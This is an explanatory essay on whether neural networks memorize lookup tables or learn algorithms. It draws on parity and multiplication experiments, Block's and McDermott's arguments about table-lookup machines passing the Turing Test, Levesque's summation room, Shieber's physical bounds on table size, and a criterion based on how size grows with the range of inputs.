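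The networks did much worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. In the parity task, each symbol in the training sequences was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Accuracy fell when the test sequences contained a different proportion of 1s, and fell sharply when they were longer than the training sequences. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and applies the same update each time, made no errors on either test.

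Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers count the 1s and then look up whether the count is odd. Counting is a rule, but the lookup uses a small table with one entry per count. A sequence of 100 random bits almost never contains more than 75 1s, so even a million training sequences would probably leave the entries above 75 empty. The networks made more errors on counts that were rare in training, which is consistent with this explanation. Liu and colleagues did not fully examine the networks' internal computations, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

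The failure is evidence that training favours tables only to a limited extent. Training did not produce a table of whole sequences, but it did produce one for a single step, where the data covered nearly all the entries the table needed. The LSTM needs only two entries, one for each state, and every training sequence contains both many times.

Liu and colleagues removed this weakness by training transformers to write out the state after each symbol and making attention favor recent tokens. The networks then learned the step-by-step solution, which is slower than the shortcut but stayed accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with different proportions of 1s.

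### Neither a table nor a method

Training can also fail to find either solution. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, using 80,800 examples that gave only the numbers and their product. It got about 1% of products right on both training and new examples, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. More passes through the data did not help, and a 12-layer network did no better.

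The same two-layer design can learn the task. Bai and colleagues trained another copy on examples that included the working, such as 48 + 360 = 408 for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. After 13 passes, the network multiplied new numbers with 100% accuracy in a single forward pass per digit.

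In 8331 × 5015, for example, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on three products of digits, 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, plus a carry of 1. These add up to 19, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 1. The network writes the answer starting from the units digit. At earlier tokens, the first layer's attention picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products. When the network reaches the hundreds digit, the second layer retrieves the products it needs from those tokens. The stored products are working space, because the network computes them again for each question.

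The network trained only on answers learned the first two digits and the last, and later the hundreds digit, but never the other four. Bai and colleagues conclude that training settled on a poor solution that ignored some of the digits it needed. Adding a second training target, the running sum at each digit, raised accuracy to 99% without any written working. The same two layers were enough in both successful cases, so a lack of depth can't explain the failure.

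The network may have failed to build a table because each example appeared too few times in training, at most about 60. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 100 repetitions to store even 1 bit per parameter. A table would not have helped with new questions, because the training examples covered only about one in a thousand pairs.

Larger models can do better. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%, and note that commercial models may use a calculator. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes their diagnosis and attributes the failure to the way the numbers are written. If the digits' products are laid out in a grid instead of a line, each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. Both explanations attribute the failure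 to how training or the input format guides the network, not to a preference for tables.

### Varying depth and width separately

Testing whether a shallow, wide shape itself favours tables would require varying depth and width separately on a task that can be solved either by a rule or by a table small enough for the network to store. Most recent experiments meet only part of this requirement. Basareh and colleagues varied depth and width separately, but mostly on random facts, which follow no rule. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) used an algorithmic task and networks of three to six layers, but added 64 units of width with each extra layer, so its comparison can't separate the effects of depth and width. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies how much of the space of possible parameters solves a task exactly, but its theory covers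 only one-layer networks, and it warns that the results may change substantially with depth.

Other comparisons keep the number of parameters fixed but measure general performance. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two language models, each with 1.01 billion parameters outside its embedding tables. The one with 36 layers was consistently better than the one with 9 wider layers. In *Sliding Networks* (2026), going from 20 layers to 100 with nearly the same number of parameters slightly raised the training loss in all four designs tested. The paper concludes that the effect of depth depends on the task and the training recipe. Neither result shows whether the shallower networks stored more of their training data.

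The chess experiments come closer, because an exact method exists and the test positions were mostly new. At equal parameter counts, Ruoss and colleagues' 4-layer network solved only about half as many puzzles as their 8-layer one. The shallower network may have relied more on stored patterns or learned a cruder rule. Its accuracy on new puzzles alone doesn't show which, but comparing it with its accuracy on the training positions would help. A network that stored its examples should do much better on the training positions, while one that learned a crude rule should fail about equally often on both.

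## The argument that tables and algorithms differ only in degree

Comparing a network's accuracy on training positions with its accuracy on new ones makes sense only if storing examples and following a rule are different things. There are three main arguments that they differ only in degree. The first is that some methods lie between a table and a search, the second is that any device can receive only a finite number of inputs, and the third is that mechanical steps can turn a program into a table.

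### Methods between table and search

The argument from continuity runs as follows:

1. Between a complete table and a pure procedure there is a series of methods, each storing slightly less than the one before.
2. Storing slightly less never changes a method from one kind of thing into another.
3. Therefore the methods at the two ends are the same kind of thing, and any boundary between them is arbitrary.

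Hellman's chains support the first premise, because lengthening them one step at a time leads from a complete table to a search that gains nothing from storage. Michie's memo functions also support it. Popplestone quotes Michie as wanting the machine's use of rule or rote to depend only on "the expediency of the moment".

The second premise is the weak one, because by the same reasoning many real differences would not exist. No single minute turns day into night, but noon differs from midnight. A series of small steps between two things shows only that the boundary between them is vague.

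Hellman's methods also have two separate parts, a list of stored pairs and a short program that rebuilds the chains. Changing the chain length changes the balance between storage and computation, but the two parts remain distinct. Even a complete table needs a short program to search it. It may be arbitrary whether a whole method counts as a table, but an engineer can tell whether each step reads a stored result or computes one.

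The argument is stronger for neural networks, where the same parameters can take part in both recall and calculation. Nanda and colleagues separated a rule from a table in their addition network, but only by studying one small model in detail. In a network where nobody can separate the two, the boundary between them may be vague for single steps as well as for whole methods.

### Equal behavior and different mechanisms

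The argument from finiteness starts from the fact that a device operating for a limited time can receive only finitely many distinguishable sequences of inputs. In principle, someone could list every sequence with the device's responses, which would produce a lookup table that behaves exactly like the device. If behavior is all that matters, the device and the table are equivalent.

The philosopher Ned Block defended the claim that the number of possible inputs is finite in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined Martians whose eyes work like movie cameras, sending the brain pictures made of black and white dots. If each picture has 100 dots and the eyes send ten pictures a second, an hour of sight has 2^3,600,000 possible sequences, which is a finite number. Block argued that human senses also have finitely many possible inputs, since rounding each stimulus finely enough would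 make no difference to the brain or to behavior.

But he denied that two systems are equivalent just because they behave the same way. In one of his examples, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He plays brilliantly on both boards, but he read about the method in a comic book and works out none of the moves himself.

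Every finite device has the same behavior as some lookup table, but that does not make the device a table. The study of time-space tradeoffs depends on this distinction. The methods on a tradeoff curve all compute the same function and differ in how much time and memory they use, which are properties of the mechanism.

### Block's machine

Block used the finiteness of inputs in a thought experiment about the Turing Test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Block used the thought experiment to argue against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

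Suppose the test lasts an hour. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which the machine's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence from it. The judge's next sentence narrows the list, and so on until the hour is over. In a smaller version, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each possible response to that, and so build a tree. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

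The machine would pass the test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and typed it in. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that someone else produced. But unlike the person at the other end of a radio, who has to hear the question first, the programmers finished their work before the judge arrived.

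One objection is that this reasoning would credit every program's intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and the answers it found would be its own. By this test, the chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained is not one of Block's machines. Most of the puzzles it solved were new to it, so nobody had given it evaluations of them to play back.

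Block returned to the example in a LessWrong discussion, where he posted as NedBlock (2010) and wrote that the machine has "the intelligence of a juke-box". He also answered the objection that the programmers would need to know every scientific theory a judge might explain to the machine. The programmers write a reply to every string of characters the judge could type, so they cover every theory, true or false, without having to think of it first.

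No such table could exist in practice, but Block needs it only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. A more serious weakness is that he can't say exactly what the machine lacks. He calls it a "richness" of information processing, which perhaps involves abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He argues that he doesn't need a full theory to give a clear counterexample, just as someone can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without being able to define life. This reply works as long as the machine clearly lacks intelligence, which the argument from transformation disputes.

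### McDermott's ground rules

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that Block's table might be an optimized version of an intelligent program. If so, anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with the same ones.

Under McDermott's first rule, the table must be exhaustive. A program could save space by storing the judge's name in a register and using the same replies for Pradeep, Fred and Michio. McDermott excludes such devices because they turn the table into an ordinary program, and because he thinks they would hardly reduce its size. If the judge can type any 500 characters, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible inputs per turn. McDermott limits the judge to 85 words, mainly from the 10,000 most common, with a few invented words and punctuation marks. That leaves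 about 10³⁶⁷ inputs per turn. Over 50 turns, this gives about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ conversations, although McDermott's own figure is 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.

McDermott's second rule forbids thinking beings from writing the table by acting out all the conversations. He starts with an actor who types Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, which is plainly cheating. He then imagines 10³⁶⁷ actors, each of whom records a reply to one possible remark before the judge types anything. The machine plays back the reply that fits. The actors then work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole tree. At every stage the judge is communicating with the actors, only with a longer delay, and McDermott sees no delay long enough to change that. Like Block, he concludes that a table written by people only passes on their thoughts.

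The third rule allows that a computer program could accurately model a person's mind, except perhaps for conscious experience. McDermott argues that without this assumption there is nothing to discuss. If no program can be intelligent, then Block's table isn't intelligent either, but not because it is a table.

### Turning a program into a table

Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha by running in a loop. On each pass, it reads the judge's remark, works out a reaction from its stored beliefs, types a reply, and updates the beliefs. McDermott proved that a series of mechanical steps can turn this loop into Block's table.

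For example, a much smaller program reads bits one at a time and reports after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Its memory is a single number p, which starts at 0. For each new bit b, the program replaces p with the remainder when p + b is divided by 2, then prints p.

If the test lasts for only two bits, a compiler can replace the loop with two copies of its instructions. After the first bit arrives, the program branches into one case for 0 and another for 1. Within each case, b and p have fixed values, so the compiler can do the addition in advance. In the case for 1, all that remains is an instruction to print 1 and a note that p is now 1. Treating the second bit the same way gives four more cases, and the program becomes a table:

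| Bits received so far | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 |

The replies are the same as before, but neither p nor the addition appears anywhere. For a test of 100 bits, the same steps would produce about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries.

In Aunt Bertha's program, each remark from the judge creates about 10³⁶⁷ cases. Within a case, the remark and her beliefs are fixed, so the compiler can replace "react to R" with "print S", where R is the remark and S is her reply. S includes the time at which each character should appear, because she would take longer to do a hard division than an easy sum. If the program uses random numbers, the compiler picks them in advance. Each case also contains her updated beliefs, which the compiler uses to work out the next replies. By the end, a belief such as her husband's name being Herb is no longer stored separately and is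 present only in the many replies that mention him.

Real compilers routinely do some of this. They write out several passes of a loop to make it run faster, and they replace calculations on fixed numbers with the results. An intelligent program's abilities during the hour stay the same throughout the process, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent.

Optimizing the program shortens its lifespan. The original parity program could process a third bit or a millionth, but its table stops after two. Aunt Bertha's table stops after an hour, though nothing in its replies would show that it was about to stop. McDermott compares it to a condemned person who keeps her faculties until her time is up.

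He also explains that the table seems stupid because people imagine a clerk looking up answers and notice that the clerk understands nothing. The lookup routine is only one part of the system, and there is no reason to expect Aunt Bertha's thoughts in that part. If the judge had given her three arithmetic problems, her later replies would reflect that, but she would have no memory of looking anything up, just as people have no memory of signals passing between parts of their brains.

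### The step a defender must reject

McDermott's argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program could have Aunt Bertha's mental states.
2. Mechanical steps can turn that program into Block's table without changing any of its replies during the hour.
3. Steps that leave the replies unchanged also leave the mental states unchanged.
4. Therefore the table could have her mental states.

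Someone who accepts that programs can think, and who follows the proof, has to reject the claim that preserving the replies preserves the mental states. The objection applies at the step where the compiler replaces "react to R" with "print S". Splitting the program into 10³⁶⁷ cases does no harm, because each case still contains the instructions for working out a reaction, but the replacement leaves only the result. McDermott describes the steps as meaning-preserving, but his proof guarantees that the output is preserved, not the processing that produces it.

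His question about when the intelligence disappears is another argument from continuity, and the defender can answer it the same way as the argument about Hellman's chains. Suppose the compiler has precomputed replies for only the first 25 of 50 exchanges. The program plays back 25 recorded replies, then loads the beliefs stored for that branch and works out the other 25. No particular number of recorded replies makes the whole program a table, but each reply was either recorded or worked out, so the defender can say that the program loses its thinking one exchange at a time as the compiler records more replies.

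The defender still has to explain why the processing matters if the replies are the same. Block suggests deciding which symbol-manipulating systems think by checking whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among our mental states. In Aunt Bertha's program, one stored record of the judge's name affects every later reply that uses it. An engineer who changed Pradeep to Michio would change all of those replies at once, whereas in the table she would have to edit each one separately. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson similarly objected, in a philosophy of mind textbook, that the table's early states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. McDermott replied that the difference is one of detail, because almost any complex program that runs for an hour also moves through a branching tree of states without repeating one.

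That dispute is about what mental states are, and the theory of computation doesn't settle it. The distinction between tables and algorithms doesn't depend on the outcome. Even if the finished table had all of Aunt Bertha's beliefs, it would have no loop, no updated memory and no general instructions for reacting to a remark. McDermott's own first rule requires this distinction, since it excludes a table with even one register. His proof shows that an algorithm can generate a table, as one can generate a table of logarithms.

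### Who did the precomputation

McDermott says that his transformations are "perfectly mindless", so his table satisfies the rule against having thinking beings write it. But to replace "react to R" with a reply, the compiler has to find the reply, and in general it can only do that by carrying out the reaction. By his third rule, the program may be thinking when it reacts. If it is, building the table would require Aunt Bertha to think through every possible hour of conversation.

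This is very close to what the second rule forbids, with copies of Aunt Bertha in place of the actors. If the actors' table only repeats thoughts they had earlier, the compiled table seems only to repeat hers. McDermott could answer that these are the thoughts of the person the table represents, whereas the actors were pretending to be someone else. That makes the compiled table's replies more plausibly Aunt Bertha's, but the table could still be a recording of her.

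Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, accepts that conclusion. He argues that using a specification of a human brain to fill in a giant lookup table would create "uncounted googols of human beings" during the precomputation. He compares the finished table to a cellphone, which can talk about consciousness only because there is a conscious person on the line. In the mailing-list message *Re: PHIL/AI: Humongous Lookup Table*, More (1997) had endorsed the same idea, that the table is a conduit to the person or program that made it. Both extend Block's radio comparison, which was about human programmers, to programs. Block allowed for this, writing that it would make no essential difference if the programmers worked out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological theory.

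A table could also come about by chance, without anyone doing the precomputation. The two-bit parity table has six entries, so filling it in at random has a one in 64 chance of getting them all right. For 100 bits, the chance is one in 2 to the power of 2.5 × 10³⁰. This is why Yudkowsky insists on asking where a table came from. A large table of good answers almost certainly depended on some computation or person, even if that person only picked it out from all the bad tables.

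However, where the answers came from is a separate question from whether the machine is intelligent. Block holds that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one written by people, because both process information in the same elementary way. Yudkowsky agrees that a table found by pure chance would not be conscious.

Suppose that a compiler, a team of actors and an accident produced tables with the same entries. The three tables would work identically from the moment the judge began to type. They would also have the same description length, because that depends only on the entries. If Aunt Bertha's program is short, it provides a short description of all three, including the one the actors improvised. Yet McDermott's rules disqualify the actors' table as a mere recording, while his argument gives the compiled table Aunt Bertha's mental states. His account therefore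 has to distinguish these two tables by their history alone, since they store the same entries and use them in the same way. Someone who thinks that intelligence depends on what a machine does when it answers has to treat all three tables alike.

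## The argument that growth in size separates them

The program that models Aunt Bertha could run for a second hour unchanged, but a table covering two hours would need the square of the number of entries in the one-hour table. So a lookup table and an algorithm can give identical answers but differ in how their size changes as the range of inputs grows.

Growth in size gives a general test for telling a lookup table from an algorithm. As the range of inputs grows, a lookup table, such as a full table of products, grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs. But the description of an algorithm, such as long multiplication, stays the same length, and only its running time or working space grows.

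The argument has to be slightly looser for circuits and neural networks, because even the best circuit needs more gates to read a longer input. For example, the tree of XOR gates for parity has n − 1 gates for n bits. The contrast is therefore between polynomial and exponential growth in size.

### The summation room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a large book. People pass in messages in Chinese, and the book tells her which characters to send back. Her replies convince Chinese speakers that she knows the language, so Searle concluded that correct behavior does not require understanding. Levesque, in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), responded with a simpler version of the room. The person inside doesn't know how to add, and the messages are lists of twenty ten-digit numbers for her to sum.

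Book A is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The first number in the list selects the chapter, the second selects the section, and after the twentieth the reader finds the sum. The book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Even a book with 10²⁰ of the entries, which Levesque put at the limit of current technology, would have only a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

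Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It has a 10 × 10 table of the sums of single digits, and four short procedures that reduce the task to lookups in this table. Suppose the running total for a column is 158 and the next digit is 7. The person looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, and keeps the 5. She looks up the carried 1 with the middle digit, 5, finds 06, and keeps the 6. She then looks up the carried 0 with the 1 and finds 01, so the new total is 165. Adding ten columns of twenty digits this way takes 600 lookups, three for each digit.

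Two other books lie between these. Book D works like Book B but takes the digits two at a time, using a 100 × 100 table. Book C relies on a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers.

| Book | Entries in its table | Lookups for twenty numbers | Change needed for forty numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 | 10⁴⁰⁰ entries |
| C | 10²⁰ | 20, plus the carries | Twice as many lookups |
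| D | 10,000 | About 300 | Twice as many lookups |
| B | 100 | 600 | Twice as many lookups |

Levesque says that someone who learns Book B, C or D learns to add, and someone who memorizes Book A does not. The size of the table can't be the reason, because Book C's table is enormous too. Its user adds in base 10¹⁰, much as a schoolchild adds in base 10. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a single lookup in the same table would give the answer, and Levesque would not call that adding, even though the stored sums are identical. Book C's procedure extends to any list with perhaps one more page of instructions, while a single lookup doesn't show how to handle a longer list.

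He concludes that nobody could produce the sums of twenty such numbers without really adding. He argues that, since a complete table is impossible, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart and combine partial results. This is plausible but unproven. A proof would have to cover every possible procedure, and complexity theorists have very few results of that kind. The argument is also only a partial reply to Searle, whose own argument was about all programs, including compact ones.

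### The longest conversation a table could hold

Block's table only has to be possible in principle, but physics limits the size of a real one. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated that limit by generously assuming the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2ᴸ plausible texts of L characters, and the table needs an entry for each. The largest possible table could therefore cover a conversation of only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

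*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowered the limit by taking the speed of light into account. At 200 words a minute, each second of conversation multiplies the number of entries by about 100,000. A table that filled the observable universe would cover 37 seconds of conversation, and a universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds. But signals from most of that table would take billions of years to arrive. Counting only the part close enough to reply in time reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A stricter bound on storage, based on a region's surface area instead of its volume, reduces it to 18 seconds.

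These figures assume storage at the limits of physics. The calculation gives 5.6 seconds for a sphere one mile in radius that holds a terabit per cubic centimeter. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post about the paper, gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which is closer to the figure for the one-mile sphere than to the theoretical maximum.

A smaller table could still pass a test if it happened to contain the judge's questions. Shieber compares the judge to someone who throws darts at a board to estimate how much of it is red. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. The probability that it does so in three quarters of a random sample is less than about one in 500 for a sample of 100, and less than one in 10²⁷ for a sample of 1,000. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly reply sensibly in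 more than half of all possible conversations of that length, which is far too many to list.

Shieber accepts Block's point that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He claims only that, given very weak assumptions about physics, a long enough test rules out machines that have memorized their replies. Other objections to the test might still succeed.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

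Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains why computer scientists treat the gap between polynomial and exponential growth as a difference in kind. He compares it to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The boundary between polynomial and exponential stays in the same place for almost any reasonable choice of machine or input encoding, whereas a factor of two in speed can depend on the details of a particular machine.

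Aaronson uses this gap against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that no computer could match a human mathematician. Aaronson assumes that nobody needs to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits with someone to judge whether they are conscious. A table of all conversations up to that length is finite, so in principle a program could pass this test by looking up its replies. Anyone who says that no computer could pass must therefore claim that every program would need an astronomical amount of time or memory. Nobody has proved this, and Aaronson sees little hope of doing so with current mathematics.

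Other writers have used the gap to decide whether a machine that passes the test has a mind. They argue that a compact program could hold a conversation only if it represented concepts, learned and reasoned. On this view, a program of polynomial size could be sentient, but an exponential table with the same replies would not be. Aaronson finds the idea very interesting but is "reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter". His caution is reasonable, because growth in size can distinguish an algorithm from a table but doesn't show which algorithms think. Many compact programs, such as the instructions for long multiplication, plainly have no minds.

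### One network has one size

A trained network has a fixed number of parameters and accepts inputs up to a fixed length. On its own, it has no growth rate, so the criterion may seem not to apply to it.

Aaronson discusses a similar problem in a footnote. Complexity theory studies what happens as inputs grow without limit, but human conversations have a maximum length. He doubts that a Turing Test of unlimited length makes sense, but says that to the extent that it does, the question is whether the resources it requires grow polynomially or exponentially.

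The books in the summation room have the same limitation. Book B as written handles only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque admits that saying its user knows how to add is a "courtesy", which we extend because we can see how easily we could adapt the book to other lists. The growth rate is a property of the method, and Book B is one instance of that method.

A trained network has a fixed size, but researchers can use the same training procedure to produce a family of networks for larger and larger ranges of inputs, and network size can grow with the range. This growth rate is only indirect evidence about any single network, because networks in the same family may use different methods. For example, training might produce tables for short inputs and a rule for long ones.

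We can compare a single network's size with the size of the list of answers it would otherwise have to store. One design mentioned earlier uses 321 parameters, or about 10,000 bits at 32 bits each, to carry out long multiplication on a grid of digits. A list of the products of all pairs of four-digit numbers takes about 2 billion bits, so a network that small can't get these products right by storing them one by one.

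The comparison can rule out a stored list but can't establish one, because a network large enough to hold the list may still use a rule, as Nanda and colleagues' addition network did. It also fails for small ranges. The 100 single-digit products take only about 700 bits, and a program for multiplying could easily be longer, so the table may be the shortest description of the function. The difference in size between the table and the program becomes clear only as the range grows.

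### Growth rates in between

Many methods grow faster than a fixed description but more slowly than a complete lookup table. The table below shows how the size of several methods changes when the input length doubles from 24 to 48 bits, ignoring constant factors. Hellman's method inverts a random function, and the last three compute parity.

| Method | Growth | 24 bits | 48 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
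| Complete table | 2ⁿ | 17 million entries | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries |
| Hellman's method, with time equal to storage | 2^(2n/3) | 65,536 pairs | 4.3 × 10⁹ pairs |
| Circuit with three levels | n × 2^√n | About 720 gates | About 5,800 gates |
| Tree of XOR gates | n − 1 | 23 gates | 47 gates |
| Program that reads one bit at a time | Constant | The same program | The same program |

The criterion therefore gives a scale instead of two classes. That is a problem only if every method must be either a table or an algorithm. The scale still has two distinct ends, and a method's position on it is informative. Hellman's store grows fourfold for every three additional bits, while the complete table grows eightfold, so his method still depends heavily on storage. The three-level circuit grows much more slowly because it computes the parity of a string from the parities of its blocks.

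An algorithm with a slower growth rate can also take more steps at practical input sizes. Aaronson compares an exponential algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps with a polynomial one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. For an input of 1,000 digits, the first takes about one step and the second takes 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰. But he argues that such cases are rare, and that polynomial algorithms have usually turned out to be the efficient ones in practice.

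The result also depends on how we measure the input. Nanda and colleagues' trigonometric method combines numbers by a rule, but it looks up each number in a table that stores ten values for it. If the method still used five frequencies for larger ranges of numbers, its storage would grow in proportion to the size of the range, while a complete addition table would grow with the square of that size. Its storage would still grow exponentially with the number of digits, because the network represents each whole number as a separate token. A method that added digit by digit would avoid that exponential growth.

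### When no method grows more slowly

Recorded facts, such as randomly assigned telephone numbers, have no short description, so any method of storing them needs space that grows in proportion to their number, as a table does. Such growth in a network therefore doesn't show that it failed to learn a rule, because there may be no rule to learn.

The criterion should therefore compare the growth of a network with the growth of the shortest description of the function it computes. For multiplication, the shortest description stays about the same length as the numbers get longer, so table-like growth would show that the network had failed to use the available structure. For a directory, the shortest description grows in proportion to the list, so a network that grows at the same rate is doing as well as possible. Language models learn both kinds of material, so we can't infer how a model handles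 either kind from the growth of the whole model.

Networks that memorize random answers may still differ from a lookup table. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on images with random labels, which no rule could predict. In some cases, the larger the dataset, the fewer times a network had to see each image before it had learned them all. There would be no obvious reason for this if the network stored each image as a separate entry. The networks also gave answers for images they had never seen, which would have no entry in a lookup table. Two networks trained on the same random labels gave different answers for these new images.

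### Networks of small tables

Every part of a system can be a lookup table even when the whole is not. A two-input AND gate is equivalent to a four-row table, so a circuit is a network of small tables. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, built learning systems from networks of lookup tables to test whether memorization alone can generalize.

A single table of training images does not generalize, because a new image almost never matches a stored one exactly. Chatterjee's networks have layers of small tables, each of which reads only a few bits from the layer before. Each entry records the most common training answer for one pattern of those bits. On several tasks based on the standard image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks did significantly better than chance on new images and came closer than a single table to the accuracy of ordinary learning methods. Adding layers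 improved the results.

The growth criterion distinguishes a network of small tables from a single complete table by how their sizes grow with the input. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so a complete table would need about 10²³⁶ entries. A network of 5,000 small tables that each read eight bits has 1.28 million. If the image had twice as many pixels and the network twice as many small tables, the number of entries in the network would double, while the number in the complete table would be squared.

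The small tables also explain why the network can generalize. Even when an image is new, most of its groups of eight pixels have probably appeared in training with the same pattern, so the tables that read them already have an entry. Liu and colleagues' parity networks relied on the same effect when they looked up a count that had appeared many times in training.

Such a network is close to the algorithms by this criterion only if the number of small tables it needs for a given accuracy grows slowly with the size of the image, and that growth has to be measured. The networks could also memorize random data, although Chatterjee found this harder, in one sense, than memorizing real data. So a network of small tables can store recorded facts or approximate a rule, and we can't tell from its design alone which it has done.

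### The Pentium divider

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers with an algorithm that produced two bits of the answer per step. At each step, the processor looked up the next digit of the answer in a table of 1,066 entries, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the remainder. It then multiplied the divisor by that digit and subtracted the result from the remainder.

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced errors in his calculations to the Pentium processor, whose lookup table for division was missing five entries. For example, the Pentium gave 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions.

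The divider is an algorithm by the growth criterion, because it could divide numbers with twice as many digits by using the same table and taking twice as many steps. A complete table of quotients for pairs of 53-bit numbers, the length used in a standard format for decimal calculations, would need about 2 × 10³¹ entries.

The Pentium fault also distinguishes the two. Each entry in a complete table contributes to one answer, so five missing entries would make five answers wrong. Intel's estimate implies that the five entries missing from the Pentium's table affected about 2 × 10²¹ pairs of 53-bit numbers, because each entry in an algorithm's table contributes to a vast number of answers. This suggests testing a system of fixed size by changing one stored item and counting how many answers change. The count would be harder to interpret in a neural network, because changing a weight can disturb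 answers that don't depend on the information stored there.

The Pentium also shows a limit of random testing. A thousand random divisions would almost certainly all have been correct. Although this would have been excellent evidence that the processor did not store a list of answers, it would have done very little to show that its algorithm was free of errors.

### Measuring size against range

Researchers could use the growth criterion to test whether shallow networks rely on tables. They would fix the number of layers and choose a task that has a rule. They would enlarge the range of inputs in steps and, at each step, record the size of the smallest network that answers new inputs correctly. A second series, with random answers for the same inputs, would show how fast a network has to grow when it can only store a list.

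Parity is an example of what the results could look like. To store random answers to every 8-bit input, a network has to hold 256 bits, which takes 128 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The threshold circuit that computes parity by counting the 1s needs 81 parameters for 8 bits. It would be hard to tell a rule from a table with only these two figures, but at 16 bits the random answers would take 32,768 parameters and the counting circuit would take 289.

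Existing studies cover parts of this design. Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest width that could learn a given number of facts, and Attri and Guth measured how the capacity a network needs depends on the size of a randomly labeled dataset. Both studies used material that follows no rule. The closest measurement for a task with a rule is Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment on sequences of rearrangements of five items, which fixed the depth at six layers and varied the width.

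The formula fitted to the results gives an increase in width of about 10% for each additional rearrangement. This is exponential growth, but a complete table would become 60 times larger with each addition, because there are 60 possible rearrangements. Even a network that divided the sequence into six blocks and looked up one block per layer would need to roughly double its tables. At a width of 1,024, the formula gives a length of 30. A complete table for that length would need about 2 × 10⁵³ entries, while a standard six-layer transformer of that width has roughly 75 million parameters. The networks grew faster than a good algorithm with unlimited depth would, but far more slowly than tables of sequences.

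Four widths are also too few to establish that the growth is exponential. A power law in which width grows as length to the power 1.67 gives the same lengths at the smallest and largest widths, and differs from the formula by only about three rearrangements in between. For a sequence of 313, however, the power law predicts a width of about 50,000, while the formula predicts 7 × 10¹⁴. If TC0 differs from NC1, as most theorists believe, theory favors the faster growth, but testing this empirically would require a much wider range of lengths.

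Several other things could distort the results:

- **Training may fail to find a small solution that exists.** Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, separates claims that a model can't represent a method from claims that it can't learn one from a feasible amount of data. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, can't represent the addition of arbitrarily long numbers. A network that fails to add may only need better training. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted from GPT-2's failures that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", and GPT-3 soon did. The smallest network that researchers find is therefore only an upper limit on the size the task requires.

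- **The number of parameters can hide the amount of storage.** Vardi and colleagues' design packs many answers into the digits of each weight, and Yu and colleagues proved that networks with so few parameters may generalize poorly. A small network is evidence of a rule only if researchers count bits, include the embedding table, and test new inputs.

- **The training data may cover less of a larger range.** If the number of examples stays fixed while the range grows, the share of possible inputs that appear in training shrinks. Varma and colleagues found that the amount of data can determine whether a network uses a table or a rule, so the curve might change for that reason alone.

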